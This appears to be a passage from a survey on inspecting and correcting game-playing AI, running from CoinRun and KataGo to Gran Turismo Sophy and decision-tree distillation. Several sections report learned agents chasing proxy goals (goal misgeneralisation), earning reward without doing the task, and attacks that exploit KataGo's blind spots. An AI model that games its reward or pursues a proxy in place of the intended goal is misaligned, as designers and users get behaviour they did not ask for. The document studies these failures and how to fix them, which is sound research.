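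Zhou and Riis attribute the failure to parity, meaning whether a count is odd or even. Someone who can see most of a chess board can usually guess who is ahead, but in Nim, hiding a single heap can leave no clue. Two control experiments support this explanation. In one, the program found the right move in the five-heap game about twice as often when a lookup table replaced its policy network. In the other, each player could take only from their own heaps, which makes taking one counter at a time the best strategy. The original kind of network learned this strategy within ten rounds of training.

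The results leave open whether other networks can learn Nim, because Zhou and Riis used one small type of network and did not try every setting. Riis (2024), in *Overcoming a Learning Bottleneck in Impartial Games*, proved that a restricted class of shallow networks cannot play perfectly on boards of every size, but ordinary networks fall outside that class. In one experiment, Riis trained a network on a million correct examples from 20-heap games, giving it both the previous and current positions. It learned to restore the exclusive-or to zero, while a network given only the current position did poorly. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) reports a similar gap between strong and perfect play in Connect Four and Chomp, which narrowed when another training signal was added.

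Better inputs and training signals can therefore help a lot, but in Riis's case the person who chose the inputs already knew the winning rule and could have coded it by hand.

### The right skills and the wrong goal

A learned player can also keep its skill in new situations but use it for the wrong purpose. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this in CoinRun, a simple game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is the only source of reward. During training, the game generated many different levels but always put the coin at the right-hand end.

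The researchers then put the coin in random places. The trained character still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. In training, "get the coin" and "go right" had earned the same reward, so the reward did not favour getting the coin. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, which they define as acting capably towards some goal in a new environment while earning little of the reward the designers intended. A trained Pong player that watched its opponent's paddle is a related case.

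Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) measured how little the coin mattered to a character trained in *CoinRun*. Over 50,000 levels with the coin in random places, the character got the coin 59.13% of the time, compared with 55.50% for a script that simply moved right with random jumps. Without that comparison, someone might have concluded that the character was looking for the coin and sometimes failing. The researchers, some of whom work for Aligned AI, raised the character's rate to 71.70% with the company's own method, which proposed two possible goals, had a person choose between them, and trained the character further on the new levels.

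More varied training helps too. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the character went to it much more often. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a character that trained with coins placed anywhere in the last 20% of a level learned to find them anywhere in a level.

A designer can vary the training to address an ambiguity only after thinking of it, and even then may not know which way a network will resolve it. Langosco and colleagues trained another player to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of the trials they counted. Colour had mattered more than shape, although following either would have earned the same reward in training. The programmer of a hand-written character would have had to write a check for colour or shape, and anyone could look up which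 one in the code.

### Compared with the old blind spots

Hand-coded players had exploitable weaknesses too. The horizon effect made chess programs throw away material, and a player could keep the utility-system guard switching back and forth. Fluri and colleagues also tested Stockfish, both with its network and with its classical evaluation, and found failures on every check. Its scores aren't directly comparable with Leela's, so the tests don't show which engine is more consistent, but they do show that learned players aren't the only ones that contradict themselves.

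A developer could at least look for an explanation in the classical evaluation's code. For example, the code adjusts a piece's value for the square it stands on, so a rotated board may well get a different score. Programmers could also foresee the horizon effect as a type of failure. Wang and colleagues knew in advance only that KataGo must have weak spots, since no program can play a game as complex as Go perfectly. Nothing in KataGo's design or training indicated that rings would be one of them. Even after the attack, comparing the network's activations on two positions that differed by a single stone traced the problem only to a few channels in one layer.

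Nobody knows the full extent of either kind of failure. The four-piece endings suggest that a learned player's mistakes can be extremely rare among all positions, and KataGo's weakness stayed hidden through years of ordinary use. But a low average error rate offers little protection against an opponent who can steer the game towards the rare positions where the player fails. Hand-coded engines may be vulnerable in the same way, and a fair comparison would require attacking one with as much computing power as was used against learned players.

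The clearest difference is in how much a repair covers. The rule against early passing completely stopped the first attack on KataGo because the programmers could state exactly when passing is safe. Searching a move deeper after every check likewise helps wherever a check delays a loss, including in untested positions. Retraining can sometimes cover a whole class of failures too. In CoinRun, varying the coin's position within a small area was enough because the designers knew which feature to vary. KataGo's developers also knew about rings and added examples of them for well over a year, but newly trained attackers kept finding rings that the examples had not prepared KataGo for.

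## How is unwanted behaviour corrected?

When a tester complains that an enemy is too aggressive, the studio has to find the cause, change the behaviour, check that nothing else has got worse, and ship the new version. Hand-written code makes the first two steps much easier, at least for people who can read it. Checking for side effects is hard whether the enemy's behaviour is hand-coded or learned.

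### Calming a hand-coded guard

Suppose the complaint is about the warehouse guard with the behaviour tree. The tester's recording shows the guard spotting an intruder from 40 metres away and running the length of the building. The log shows that "intruder in sight?" returned Success, and the designer can see that this check has no distance limit. Adding "intruder within 15 metres?" to the chase sequence fixes this but creates a new problem, which the designer can find by reading down the tree. If an intruder stands quietly in plain view 20 metres away, the chase sequence now returns Failure, and the guard patrols as if nobody were there.

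The designer could instead move the noise branch above the chase branch. Running intruders make noise, so the guard would often walk to the noise rather than chase them. But a player could then throw a bottle into a corner and walk past a guard who was looking straight at them.

Changes to a utility system are harder to judge. In the earlier example, retreating scores 1 − health/100 and chasing scores 1 − distance/20. To make the guard less aggressive, the designer multiplies the chase score by 0.8. With health 40 and an intruder 6 metres away, chasing falls from 0.7 to 0.56, below the 0.6 for retreating, so the wounded guard now retreats. A guard with health 100 behaves as before, because retreating scores 0 and chasing still scores higher at any distance under 20 metres. If the tester was complaining about healthy guards, the change doesn't fix the problem and makes wounded guards retreat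 more readily.

Professional developers described similar trouble in the 2020 interviews by Jacob and colleagues. One adjusted utility curves for the creatures in an online game and saw no immediate difference in their behaviour. Several engineers could not tell whether a change had made any tangible difference.

The person who hears a complaint about a character may not be able to change its behaviour. Seven of the 17 interviewees stressed how much designers need control over characters. One designer's studio had a policy of keeping much of the logic in blocks of code instead of in the behaviour tree. Designers could reorder the blocks and make a few other changes themselves, but they had to ask an engineer to write new blocks or add settings to existing ones. Engineers could read the code for an enemy character, while the designer could see only part of how it worked.

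Developers also fix characters by adding special cases. The boss monster that stood still when players hid from it got a script on top of its behaviour tree. The script made it walk away from the hiding place to lure the player out, then returned control to the tree. Such a script takes little work to add and leaves the rest of the monster's behaviour alone, but it covers only the situation that someone noticed. Another developer could not adapt existing characters' trees to new scenarios, even when the old and new scenarios had a lot in common.

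### Testing a change by playing matches

Stockfish's developers test whether a change helped by playing the new version against the old one. Their system, Fishtest, spreads the games over many contributed computers and applies a sequential probability ratio test, which ends a match as soon as the result is clear enough. *Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, a guide for engine programmers, calls this the state-of-the-art way to test an engine's strength during development.

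The test compares two hypotheses, for example that the change gains nothing and that it gains 5 Elo. Each hypothesis gives a probability for a win, a draw and a loss. Call these w₀, d₀ and l₀ if the change gains nothing, and w₁, d₁ and l₁ if it gains 5 Elo. After W wins, D draws and L losses, the program computes the log-likelihood ratio

LLR = W ln(w₁/w₀) + D ln(d₁/d₀) + L ln(l₁/l₀)

The test accepts the change if the log-likelihood ratio (LLR) rises above ln((1 − β)/α) and rejects it if the LLR falls below ln(β/(1 − α)). Here α is the tolerated risk of accepting a worthless change, and β is the tolerated risk of rejecting a good one. With both set to 5%, the limits are +2.94 and −2.94, and the match continues while the LLR is between them.

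Suppose that a worthless change would lead to 20% wins, 60% draws and 20% losses, and that a gain of about 5 Elo would lead to 20.7%, 60% and 19.3%. Each win then adds 0.0344 to the LLR, each loss subtracts 0.0356, and draws leave it alone. If the match has not stopped earlier, the position after 10,000 games might be any of these:

| Wins | Draws | Losses | LLR | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
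| 2,080 | 6,000 | 1,920 | +3.15 | Accept |
| 2,040 | 6,000 | 1,960 | +0.35 | Keep playing |
| 1,990 | 6,000 | 2,010 | −3.15 | Reject |

Even a version that won every game would need 86 wins to pass, because the test compares two small differences in strength and each win is only weak evidence for one over the other. A developer of the engine Komodo saw this when he tested the engine at a search depth of eight moves against a depth of seven. The match continued until the score was 149 wins, 30 losses and 94 draws, long after the winner was obvious. In *sprt and margin of error*, Linscott replied that Fishtest's settings were meant for measuring small improvements and that he would probably choose others for a change worth 60 or 70 Elo.

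Fishtest now uses a refined version. According to Stockfish's *Fishtest Mathematics*, it counts games in pairs, with five possible results from two losses to two wins, so it needs substantially fewer games. It estimates unknown quantities from the games and checks for computers whose results differ suspiciously from the rest. It can also tune numbers automatically by changing many of them slightly at once and keeping the direction that scores better.

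Because the test uses only game results, it works equally well when the change is a new neural network. Chess programmers therefore kept their main check for side effects when they adopted learned evaluations. Debian's *SPRT.cpp*, a file from the learned Go program Leela Zero, also contains the formula above. But the test covers only playing strength, so a change that made Stockfish attack more recklessly would pass if it also won more games.

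Game developers have no such number for most complaints. One designer told Jacob and colleagues that the most important criterion was "Is it fun?" Automated tests can tell whether a character gets stuck or wins too often, but a person has to judge whether the calmer guard is still frightening. Some independent developers had no testers and did all the testing themselves. An engineer at a large studio considered test automation a powerful solution, but said it lost out to other priorities when a game was already in trouble.

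### A misspelled setting and a random move

Players of *Aliens: Colonial Marines* had the opposite complaint, that its enemies were not threatening enough. The game came out in February 2013, and a reviewer described aliens that got stuck on the ceiling and ran in circles. One line in a settings file was supposed to connect the aliens to a "tether" system, which according to PCGamesInsider.biz's *A typo sort of crippled Aliens* managed their commands. Shortened, it reads:

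```
AttachXenoToTether -> AttachPawnToTeather
```

The second name has an extra "a". Engadget's *Did a single typo screw up the AI in 'Aliens* (2018) reports that a modder, James Dickinson, published the correction in late 2017, more than four years after the game's release. The fix was to delete one letter from a plain text file on each player's computer.

PC Gamer's *All this time, Aliens* confirmed the spelling error and tested the correction. It reports that the aliens became considerably more aggressive and much better at tracking the player, including one that kept up when the reporter ran away, which would normally have confused it. The size of the effect is uncertain, because he noticed less difference in some situations, could not tell how much of the clumsiness the typo had caused, and knew which version he was playing. The article also mentions a similar spelling error in *Civilization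 6*, confirmed by its developer, that distorted how computer-controlled leaders allocated resources.

To find the extra letter, someone needed a reason to look at that line, but no skill in reading neural networks. When a game starts normally but has bad enemies, there is little reason to suspect a settings file. The readable file made the fault trivial to repair once someone had found it, but didn't lead anyone to it.

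Deep Blue's builders knew about a bug in the program before they could fix it. In a training match against the grandmaster Larry Christiansen, a smaller version of the machine suddenly gave up a pawn. A software fault related to how the program managed its time had made it play a random move. The fault reappeared in game one against Kasparov in May 1997. Deep Blue was already losing and had found a rook move that would prolong the game, but it played a different rook move that lost at once. Joseph Hoane worked late that night and fixed the bug, which had troubled the team for more than a month.

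This account comes from Hsu's memoir *Behind Deep Blue*. In *Did a bug in Deep Blue lead to Kasparov's defeat?*, Hyatt first dismissed the random move as nonsense, then accepted it after another forum user quoted the relevant pages. Murray Campbell described the same bug to the radio reporter Foo in *Kasparov vs. Deep Blue* (2014). The Conversation's *Twenty years on from Deep Blue vs Kasparov* also reports that the team fixed it before the second game.

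The programmers fixed the fault in one night, but it had survived for over a month even though they had written every line of the program. Faults that depend on timing are hard to reproduce, which may explain the delay. The programmers could tell that the strange move was an accident, but someone who had only the moves could reasonably take it for a plan. Campbell had heard that Kasparov's team stayed up analysing the move for its logic, and he suspected that it led Kasparov to overestimate the machine in game two. Kasparov's aide, speaking for him, called this ridiculous and said the move had no effect on his later play.

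### Changing the reward in Gran Turismo

If a learned player is too aggressive, its designers can change what training rewards, but they cannot look for a line of code that causes the aggression. Sony's racing program Gran Turismo Sophy is an example of this approach applied to almost the same problem the tester complained about. *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) describes the effort to make it beat the best human players without driving in ways that race stewards would punish.

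The reward is a weighted sum. In *A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing in Gran Turismo* (2025), which describes a later racing program, it has eight terms:

reward = λ₁ × progress + λ₂ × shortcut penalty + … + λ₈ × eighth term

Progress is the distance gained along the centre line of the track since the last step, and each λ is a weight that the designers choose. Anyone who knows racing can read this formula, but designers need to know how changing a weight will change the driving, and they can't learn that from the formula.

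Wurman and colleagues found that rewarding progress alone did not produce good racing. Sophy learned to follow an opponent that was fast enough and collect its reward without risking a crash. They therefore added a reward for gaining ground on nearby cars and an equal penalty for losing it.

Collisions were harder to correct. Racing rules allow some accidental contact, and stewards decide who was at fault from the context. The game gave Sophy only a signal that two cars had touched. The researchers tried several penalties based on an analysis of each collision, but as they modelled blame more accurately, stewards and test drivers judged Sophy's driving much too aggressive. A programmer might well have expected a more accurate rule to produce more considerate driving. One plausible explanation is that any formula for blame excuses some contacts, and training reinforces those that give the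 car an advantage.

For the final races, Sophy's developers penalised it for every collision, whoever caused it, and added further penalties for collisions that stewards would probably find unacceptable. To test this, they trained versions with parts of these penalties removed and raced four copies of each against four copies of the finished Sophy. The altered versions had more questionable collisions, and the test drivers and stewards rejected them as unsporting. Sophy remained competitive with the full penalties, and in October 2021 four Sophy cars outscored four of the world's best human drivers 104 points to 52 over three races.

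Other parts of the training affected aggression as well:

| Change to training | Effect on Sophy |
|---|---|
| Only the game's built-in drivers as opponents | Too aggressive |
| An aggressive opponent | Less competitive |
| Only copies of itself as opponents | Poorly prepared for people who brake early, and liable to run into them |
| No penalty for leaving the track | Slower laps, and fewer that stayed within the limits |

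A designer who wanted a calmer Sophy therefore had at least two things to adjust, the penalties and the opponents, and had to set each with the other in mind. The last row is the strangest, since cutting corners would seem to save time.

A learned policy can get worse at a skill during training even when nobody changes the training setup. Wurman and colleagues repeatedly tested whether Sophy could overtake by using the low-pressure air behind another car. Within a single training run, the success rate rose and fell from one saved version to the next because the stored experience used for training kept changing. A team that retrains to fix one fault therefore has to test the old skills again, and cannot assume that the fix caused any loss it finds.

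Retraining does not always fix the whole fault. New attackers repeatedly beat KataGo even after it was retrained. Sophy's correction had an easier test, because its opponents were trying to win races rather than looking for situations in which it would break racing etiquette.

### How long a second attempt takes

Slow retraining was one of the main complaints in the 2020 interviews. A designer who used reinforcement learning said that each round of setting a goal, training, watching the result and adjusting the settings took days instead of hours. The equipment could run only one experiment at a time, which limited how many ideas the designer could try. An engineer recalled an early attempt that collected five samples of play a second, although learning anything useful took millions. Collecting a million samples at that rate would take more than two days, and the engineer estimated a couple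 of weeks for the whole run. Commercial games were hard to speed up because their physics degraded at higher speeds, and faults in unfinished versions, such as attacks that did not work, blocked training altogether.

After a training run, the team still had to find out how the character behaved. Three of the interviewees found this hard to predict from graphs of training statistics. One had learned to distrust very high rewards, because they could mean the character had found a way to earn reward without doing the task. Another pointed out that better numbers did not necessarily make the character more enjoyable to play against, so the team regularly played against it and watched recordings.

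These interviews are old, and training methods and computers have improved since. The interviewees who used reinforcement learning were also building demonstrations in industrial research labs, not finished products. But training for a demanding game is still slow. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) reports that a production-level Sophy takes about ten days to train on one high-end graphics processor and a dozen PlayStation 4 consoles. It also describes reward design as still largely manual trial and error.

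Their own system automates much of that trial and error. A designer describes the desired driving in words, and a language model writes several reward functions as code. The system briefly trains a driver with each of the most promising functions. A second model then compares the drivers in pairs, using video and driving data, and picks the best. A person comments on that driver, and the language model writes new reward functions.

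The system also discards some bad rewards before any training. It keeps earlier comparisons between stretches of driving and checks whether a new reward function would give the better stretch a higher average reward. If the function agrees with P out of n comparisons, its score is

σ = (2P − n) / n

A reward function that agrees with 45 of 60 comparisons scores 0.5, one that agrees with all of them scores 1, and random guessing would score about 0. Only the highest-scoring functions go on to training. This lets a designer catch a reward function that favours the wrong driving in a recording before training a program on it, but not one that ranks all the recorded driving correctly and has a loophole that no one has exploited yet.

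Ma and colleagues produced racing programs competitive with Sophy, using models that were already dated by the end of 2026. They tested one car on one track, and one of the researchers supplied all the human comments. Each short run used a fifth of the usual training, but the final program still needed the full amount. The system reduces the designer's work more than it reduces computation, and a person still learns how the program behaves by watching it drive.

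### Patching one situation at a time

Retraining is much faster when the change applies only to situations the designer can name. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi (2021), in *Interactive Explanations*, built a learned player for a clone of *Super Mario Bros.* that let people correct it this way. Its policy used a short list of named variables, such as the distance to the nearest enemy and whether a cliff was nearby.

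Users paused the game when the bot made a mistake and could ask why it had not taken another action, such as jumping. To correct the behaviour, they chose the relevant variables, a better action and a goal, such as killing the enemy. The system then trained briefly in a small environment that matched this description, with the goal as the only reward. It added the new behaviour to the main policy for every matching state. This took between 5 and 30 seconds on a laptop.

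Thirteen people without expertise in reinforcement learning tried to fix three faults that stopped the bot from finishing a level. They took 24.67 minutes on average, and only one of them failed to fix a fault that blocked the level. For comparison, the researchers trained eight new bots with altered rewards, which took three to seven hours each. Two of those bots still had all three faults. The other six no longer had two of the faults but still ran into enemies when there were coins overhead.

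These patches resemble special-case scripts. Two patches with contradictory goals can create new faults when they affect similar states. Five of the 13 users could not make all the changes they wanted, partly because the variables could not express them. The method also depends on someone choosing good variables by hand. A network that learns from pixels usually has no named variables, which makes it harder for a designer to describe which states a patch should cover.

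### Editing a network while it runs

Researchers can also change a network's behaviour without retraining it, by altering its activations during play. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) tried this on a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained to reach cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always in the top right corner region. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes headed for the corner instead.

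The researchers first looked for where the network stored the cheese's position. A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of activations, and in 11 of them high values followed the cheese around the maze. To test these 11 channels, the researchers replaced their activations with ones from other mazes and checked the network's preferred move at the point where the routes to the cheese and the corner divide. The move changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place.

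To make the network lose interest in the cheese, they ran it on a maze with the cheese and on the same maze without it, and subtracted one set of activations from the other:

v = a(maze with cheese) − a(same maze without cheese)

During play, they then replaced the activations a at that layer with a + αv. In a test on 100 mazes, setting α = −1 removed what the cheese had added and made the network much less likely to turn towards the cheese. The network often behaved as if it could not see the cheese. The edit needed no new training data and took only two extra runs of the network to prepare.

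A studio might hope to make a learned enemy less aggressive in the same way, by subtracting whatever the sight of the player adds. But the studio presumably wants the enemy to keep noticing the player, and the maze edit offered no such middle setting. The researchers tried other values of α and found no appreciable improvement. Adding the vector instead of subtracting it did not strengthen the network's tendency to go to the cheese. A similar vector for the top right-hand corner drew the network towards the corner when added, but did not keep it away when subtracted.

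The researchers could also redirect the network by setting one of that layer's 32,768 activations to +5.5, which often made it walk to the matching part of the maze. This worked worst for squares far from its usual route to the corner. On mazes of 13 × 13 squares, an index of how readily the network took the direct path to a chosen square averaged 0.647 with one edited channel and 0.695 with all 11. Moving the cheese itself worked better than either, so the network must have other ways of tracking the cheese that the researchers had not found.

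An edit that misses some of these routes may work in most mazes but fail where the missed routes determine the network's moves. The 11% of moves that changed when the cheese had not moved suggest that an edit could also change other behaviour, because the same channels carry other information that affects where the network goes.

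## Can a learned policy be turned into a program that people can read and edit?

Changing a network's activations can change its behavior, but nobody can read the resulting policy. Distillation instead fits a short program to the network's choices. People can read the program, edit it, or run it in place of the network. This works well for several Atari games if other software has already identified the objects on the screen. On harder tasks, the program often plays much worse than the network or grows too long for anyone to follow.

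Most of these programs start as decision trees. Each inner node holds a test, such as whether the ball is higher than the paddle, and each leaf names an action. To choose a move, the player starts at the top and follows the test results down to a leaf. An algorithm picks these tests, whereas a designer writes a behaviour tree like the guard's by hand.

### Fitting a tree to a network

The simplest method is to record the network's games and fit a tree to its choices. But the tree will sometimes choose differently, and its mistakes lead to positions that the network never reached, for which the tree has no examples. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, deal with this problem through an algorithm called VIPER, which takes its examples from the tree's own games:

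1. Play several games with the current tree and record every state it visits. In the first round there is no tree yet, so the network plays.
2. Label each state with the action the network would have chosen there.
3. Add these examples to those from earlier rounds.
4. Draw a training sample in which states appear more often if a wrong choice there could cost a lot.
5. Fit a new tree to the sample and return to step 1.
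6. After a fixed number of rounds, test all the trees and keep the best.

The weight of a state s in step 4 is

w(s) = V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a)

As before, Q(s, a) is the expected reward after action a in state s, here with the network choosing all later actions. V(s) is the expected reward if the network also chooses the action in s. The weight is therefore the expected reward lost by taking the worst action in s instead of the network's choice. Suppose the ball in Pong is far away, and Q is 0.91 for staying still, 0.90 for moving up and 0.89 for moving down. If the network stays still, the weight is only 0.02. When the ball is about to reach the paddle, Q might be 0.9 for moving up and −0.7 for moving down. If the network moves up, the weight is 1.6, so this state is 80 times as likely as the first to enter the sample.

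A standard algorithm fits the tree by trying many possible tests and keeping the one that best separates the examples by action. It measures how mixed a group is by 1 − (p₁² + p₂² + …), where each p is one action's share of the group. A group that is half "up" and half "down" scores 0.5, and one that is 90% "up" and 10% "down" scores 0.18. The algorithm then splits each group again in the same way.

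Bastani and colleagues use an imaginary corridor to show why counting a tree's mistakes isn't enough. A large reward lies behind a side door near the left end, and a slightly smaller one lies at the right end. The network walks left and turns in at the door. A tree that always goes left agrees with the network everywhere except at the door, where it walks past and earns nothing, while one that always goes right earns nearly the full reward despite disagreeing almost everywhere.

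In Atari Pong, VIPER needed a tree of 769 nodes to match the network's perfect score, while the same procedure without weights needed 7,967. But Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024) compared the two on Pong in *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* and found that trees of equal size played about equally well on average. They suggest that their own trees' more flexible tests, or the way they limited tree size, might explain why their result differed.

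### A proof about a simplified Pong

Bastani and colleagues proved that a decision tree with 31 nodes never misses the ball in a simplified version of Pong. The game has no opponent. One paddle slides along the bottom of a screen 30 units wide and 20 high, and the ball bounces off the other three sides. The state consists of five numbers, two for the ball's position, two for its velocity and one for the paddle's position. The researchers first trained a network, which had 600 neurons according to their poster. The network and the tree both got a perfect score in 50 test games of up to 250 steps.

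Test games can't rule out a miss from some other starting position, or later in a longer game. To cover games of any length, the researchers set out to prove that a ball starting in the top half of the screen always returns there within 40 steps. Each return would put the ball back in the top half, so the same proof would apply again, however long the game lasted. The limit is 40 because they assumed the ball moves at least one unit up or down per step, so 40 steps are enough for it to cross the screen and come back.

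The ball moves in a straight line between bounces, and every test in the tree compares a number with a threshold. The researchers could therefore use linear inequalities entirely to describe a starting state from which the ball fails to return in time. A program called Z3 either finds such a state or proves that none exists.

Z3 found that when the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle moved back and forth and could miss it. The researchers used this example to find a group of states where the tree chose a clearly bad action. They added one test at the top of the tree that picks a safer action in those states, and Z3 then proved that no failures remained. Making the paddle one unit longer also worked. Each check took less than five seconds.

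The original network did not fail from the starting state that Z3 found, so distillation had introduced the fault. But the researchers could not tell whether the network would fail from some other state, and after repairing the tree they knew far more about it than about the network.

The proof depends on having exact formulas for how the ball moves. Bastani and colleagues had none for the real Atari game, so they could not prove that their 769-node tree never loses it. Someone also has to state the right requirement to prove. In another test, the researchers trained a network to balance a pole on a moving cart and extracted a tree from it. Both got perfect scores, which only required that the pole not fall too far. But neither was stable, meaning that neither was sure to bring the pole to rest upright.

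### What Pong players had learned to watch

By reading a decision tree, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) found that programs trained to play Pong were tracking the wrong object. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* describes players called SCoBots, built in stages that a person can inspect. The first stage lists the objects on the screen with their positions and other properties. The second uses human-written formulas to compute relations between them, such as distances and speeds. A small network learns to choose actions from these numbers, and VIPER then turns that network into a tree. SCoBots were competitive with ordinary networks that learn from pixels on nine Atari games.

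The researchers could follow the path through the tree that led to the action chosen at a given moment of play. In Pong, the action depended mostly on the vertical distance between the player's paddle and the enemy's, and little on the ball. This works because the game's built-in enemy follows the ball up and down with a small delay. Over 100,000 frames, the heights of the enemy's paddle and the ball had a correlation of 99.6%. The ball also flickers on the screen, which may make the paddle more reliable to track.

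Importance maps, the usual way of inspecting a pixel-based network, had not revealed this. They highlight the parts of the screen that most affect the network's choice, but they can't show how the network uses those parts. For Pong-playing networks, the maps highlighted the ball and both paddles, which looks sensible.

To test the explanation, Delfosse and colleagues made the enemy invisible while it went on playing. Both the SCoBots and the pixel-based networks dropped to about random play. This is the same kind of failure as in CoinRun, because in ordinary Pong "follow the ball" and "follow the enemy" produce almost the same moves.

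To correct the SCoBots, the researchers deleted the enemy from the list of objects and retrained them. The retrained players did well with the enemy visible or hidden. In the ordinary game, they averaged 17.5 points on a scale from −21 to 21, compared with 17.2 for SCoBots that could use the enemy's position, so the correction did not lower their score. The researchers could make this correction because "enemy" was a separate, named input, which a network that learns from pixels lacks.

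Named objects also make it easier to write new rewards, but the results can still be surprising. In the game *Skiing*, the researchers rewarded the player for its position relative to the two flags it should pass between, and it learned to stop between them. After they added a reward for speed, the player reached human scores.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) looked for similar shortcuts in 17 Atari games by changing values in the games' memory during play. In one version of *Pong*, the enemy stands still while the ball travels towards the trained player. In a version of *Freeway*, a game about getting a chicken across a road, all the cars have stopped. People handle these simplified games at least as well as the originals, but every type of trained player did significantly worse overall. SCoBots' performance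 fell the least, by about 20%, though one pixel-based method still scored above expert humans on average after its decline. Working with named objects seems to help, but it doesn't prevent a player from learning shortcuts.

### Two edits to a printed program

INTERPRETER, a 2024 system by Kohler and colleagues, also prints the tree as a short Python program. Its tests can compare two numbers, as in "Player.y − Ball.y ≤ −0.59". An ordinary decision tree compares only one number with a fixed threshold in each test, so it needs many tests to approximate a simple idea such as "the ball is above the paddle". On the Atari games, trees without these two-number comparisons could not come close to the networks' performance, even with many nodes.

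With 64 nodes, INTERPRETER's programs matched or beat the network on six of eight Atari games. Extraction took a few minutes on a laptop processor. The printed Pong program has only six conditions, and one of them contains the same mistake that SCoBots had revealed:

```
if Enemy.y <= 0.25:
    return "LEFT"
else:
    return "RIGHT"
```

LEFT and RIGHT are the joystick signals that move the paddle down and up. Kohler and colleagues only replaced `Enemy.y` with `Ball.y`. In the ordinary game the two heights are nearly always the same, so the edited program played equally well. It also kept its score, without retraining, in the version where the enemy stops moving. They did not test it with the enemy hidden, but a reader can see that the edited program no longer uses the enemy's position, so hiding the enemy could not affect its choices.

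A second edit changed what the player was trying to do. In *Seaquest*, the player steers a submarine, and the manual describes the goal as rescuing divers. The game gives points for shooting enemies but no separate reward for each rescued diver, so trained players fight sharks and don't bring the divers they collect to the surface. The researchers put this instruction at the top of a 32-node program:

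```
if diver_0.x > 0: return "UP"
```

The condition checks the horizontal position of an object called `diver_0`. An absent object apparently has a position of zero, so the condition tests whether there is a diver to rescue. If there is, the program steers up towards the surface and skips all its other rules. The share of cases in which the program saved at least one diver rose from 18.6% to 98.5%.

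A reader can also see a possible drawback of the edit in the instruction. The tests for sharks and enemy submarines come later, so while the condition holds, the player's submarine rises without shooting or dodging. A designer who objects to this can see where to add an exception, as with the guard's behaviour tree.

### How readable are the programs?

Kohler and colleagues asked 19 machine-learning practitioners to compare a Pong program from their method, INTERPRETER, with policies from three other methods. The SCoBots policy appeared as a list of rules, while the other two used polynomial equations and logic. The participants rated each policy from 0 to 10 on four questions: whether they could tell which inputs mattered, whether they could follow how the policy used them, how much they trusted it, and how easily they could correct it. INTERPRETER got the highest ratings.

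This is weak evidence that people can oversee such programs. The participants gave opinions without having to predict an action or repair a fault, and they were told on the form that they didn't need to read the policies carefully. They all worked in machine learning, and Pong is one of the simplest games. The two successful edits are better evidence, though the researchers who built the system made both.

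Because user studies are expensive, *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) proposes two substitutes. The researchers write every policy as plain step-by-step code, then measure how long the computer takes to choose one action and how many bytes the code occupies. They use time to estimate the effort of working out a single choice, and size to estimate the effort of reading the whole policy. A large decision tree can be fast but take up many bytes, since each choice follows only one path through it. They repeat researcher Zachary Lipton's argument that a very deep tree can be harder to read than a compact neural network. After distilling about 40,000 policies, they found no type of policy that gave the best balance of readability and reward on every task.

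Size is the main obstacle outside simple games. To imitate a network controlling HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, VIPER needed a tree with 9,757 nodes. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (Ringer and Tokic, 2026) limited its trees to 1,024 leaves, still far more than most people could keep track of. The trees earned 56% of the network's reward on HalfCheetah and 46% on the walking robot Walker2d. INTERPRETER had matched a HalfCheetah network with much smaller trees, so how the tree is extracted evidently matters, but it also failed on Walker2d.

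Ringer and Tokic then tried to make the trees smaller. Their method counts how often play reaches each node, removes the least visited ones, and plays again to measure the reward. If the reward has dropped too far, the method restores them. On a moon-landing task where the network averaged 262 points, the results were uneven:

| Leaves in the tree | Average reward |
|---|---|
| 1,024 | 236.5 |
| 654 | 219.0 |
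| 126 | 163.5 |
| 32 | 206.4 |

The tree with 32 leaves kept more than three quarters of the network's reward and is short enough to read. However, its rewards varied widely from game to game and, according to the paper, some rarely visited nodes are crucial.

If a complete model of the environment is available, a tool can calculate how much reward is lost by using a smaller tree. *dtControl 2+ε* (Kinská, Křetínský and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with a robot on a hillside that has to reach a repair site without hitting obstacles. At every step there is a 10% chance that it slides south. An earlier tool needed 33 nodes to describe the best policy. The new tool produces a tree with five nodes and guarantees that the probability of success falls by no more than 0.001. Under the smaller tree, the robot goes up to the top edge, then right, then down.

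The five-node tree is much easier to understand because it omits what the best policy does in unlikely situations. A robot following it sometimes goes up where moving right would be safer, and risks sliding repeatedly until it hits an obstacle. That may be acceptable for a robot that runs the small tree. It is a more serious problem if someone reads the tree as an explanation of a larger policy, because a policy's weaknesses may appear only in unusual situations, as KataGo's did.

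*ReShap* (2026) prunes its printed trees to a depth of three for readability, which leaves at most eight leaves, but the reported scores and agreement with the network come from the full trees. For moon landing, the printed tests refer to position, speed and angle. For the Atari games, they refer to F₁ to F₁₆, sixteen features that a network computed from the pixels, so a reader can follow the tree without knowing what F₇ stands for.

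### Objects that the program cannot see

SCoBots and INTERPRETER avoid unnamed features by starting from objects' positions instead of pixels. Both use OCAtari, which reads those positions directly from the game's memory. A studio could do the same for a character in its own game. A robot with a camera has no such record of where objects are, and a network that finds them in the camera's images would itself be difficult to inspect.

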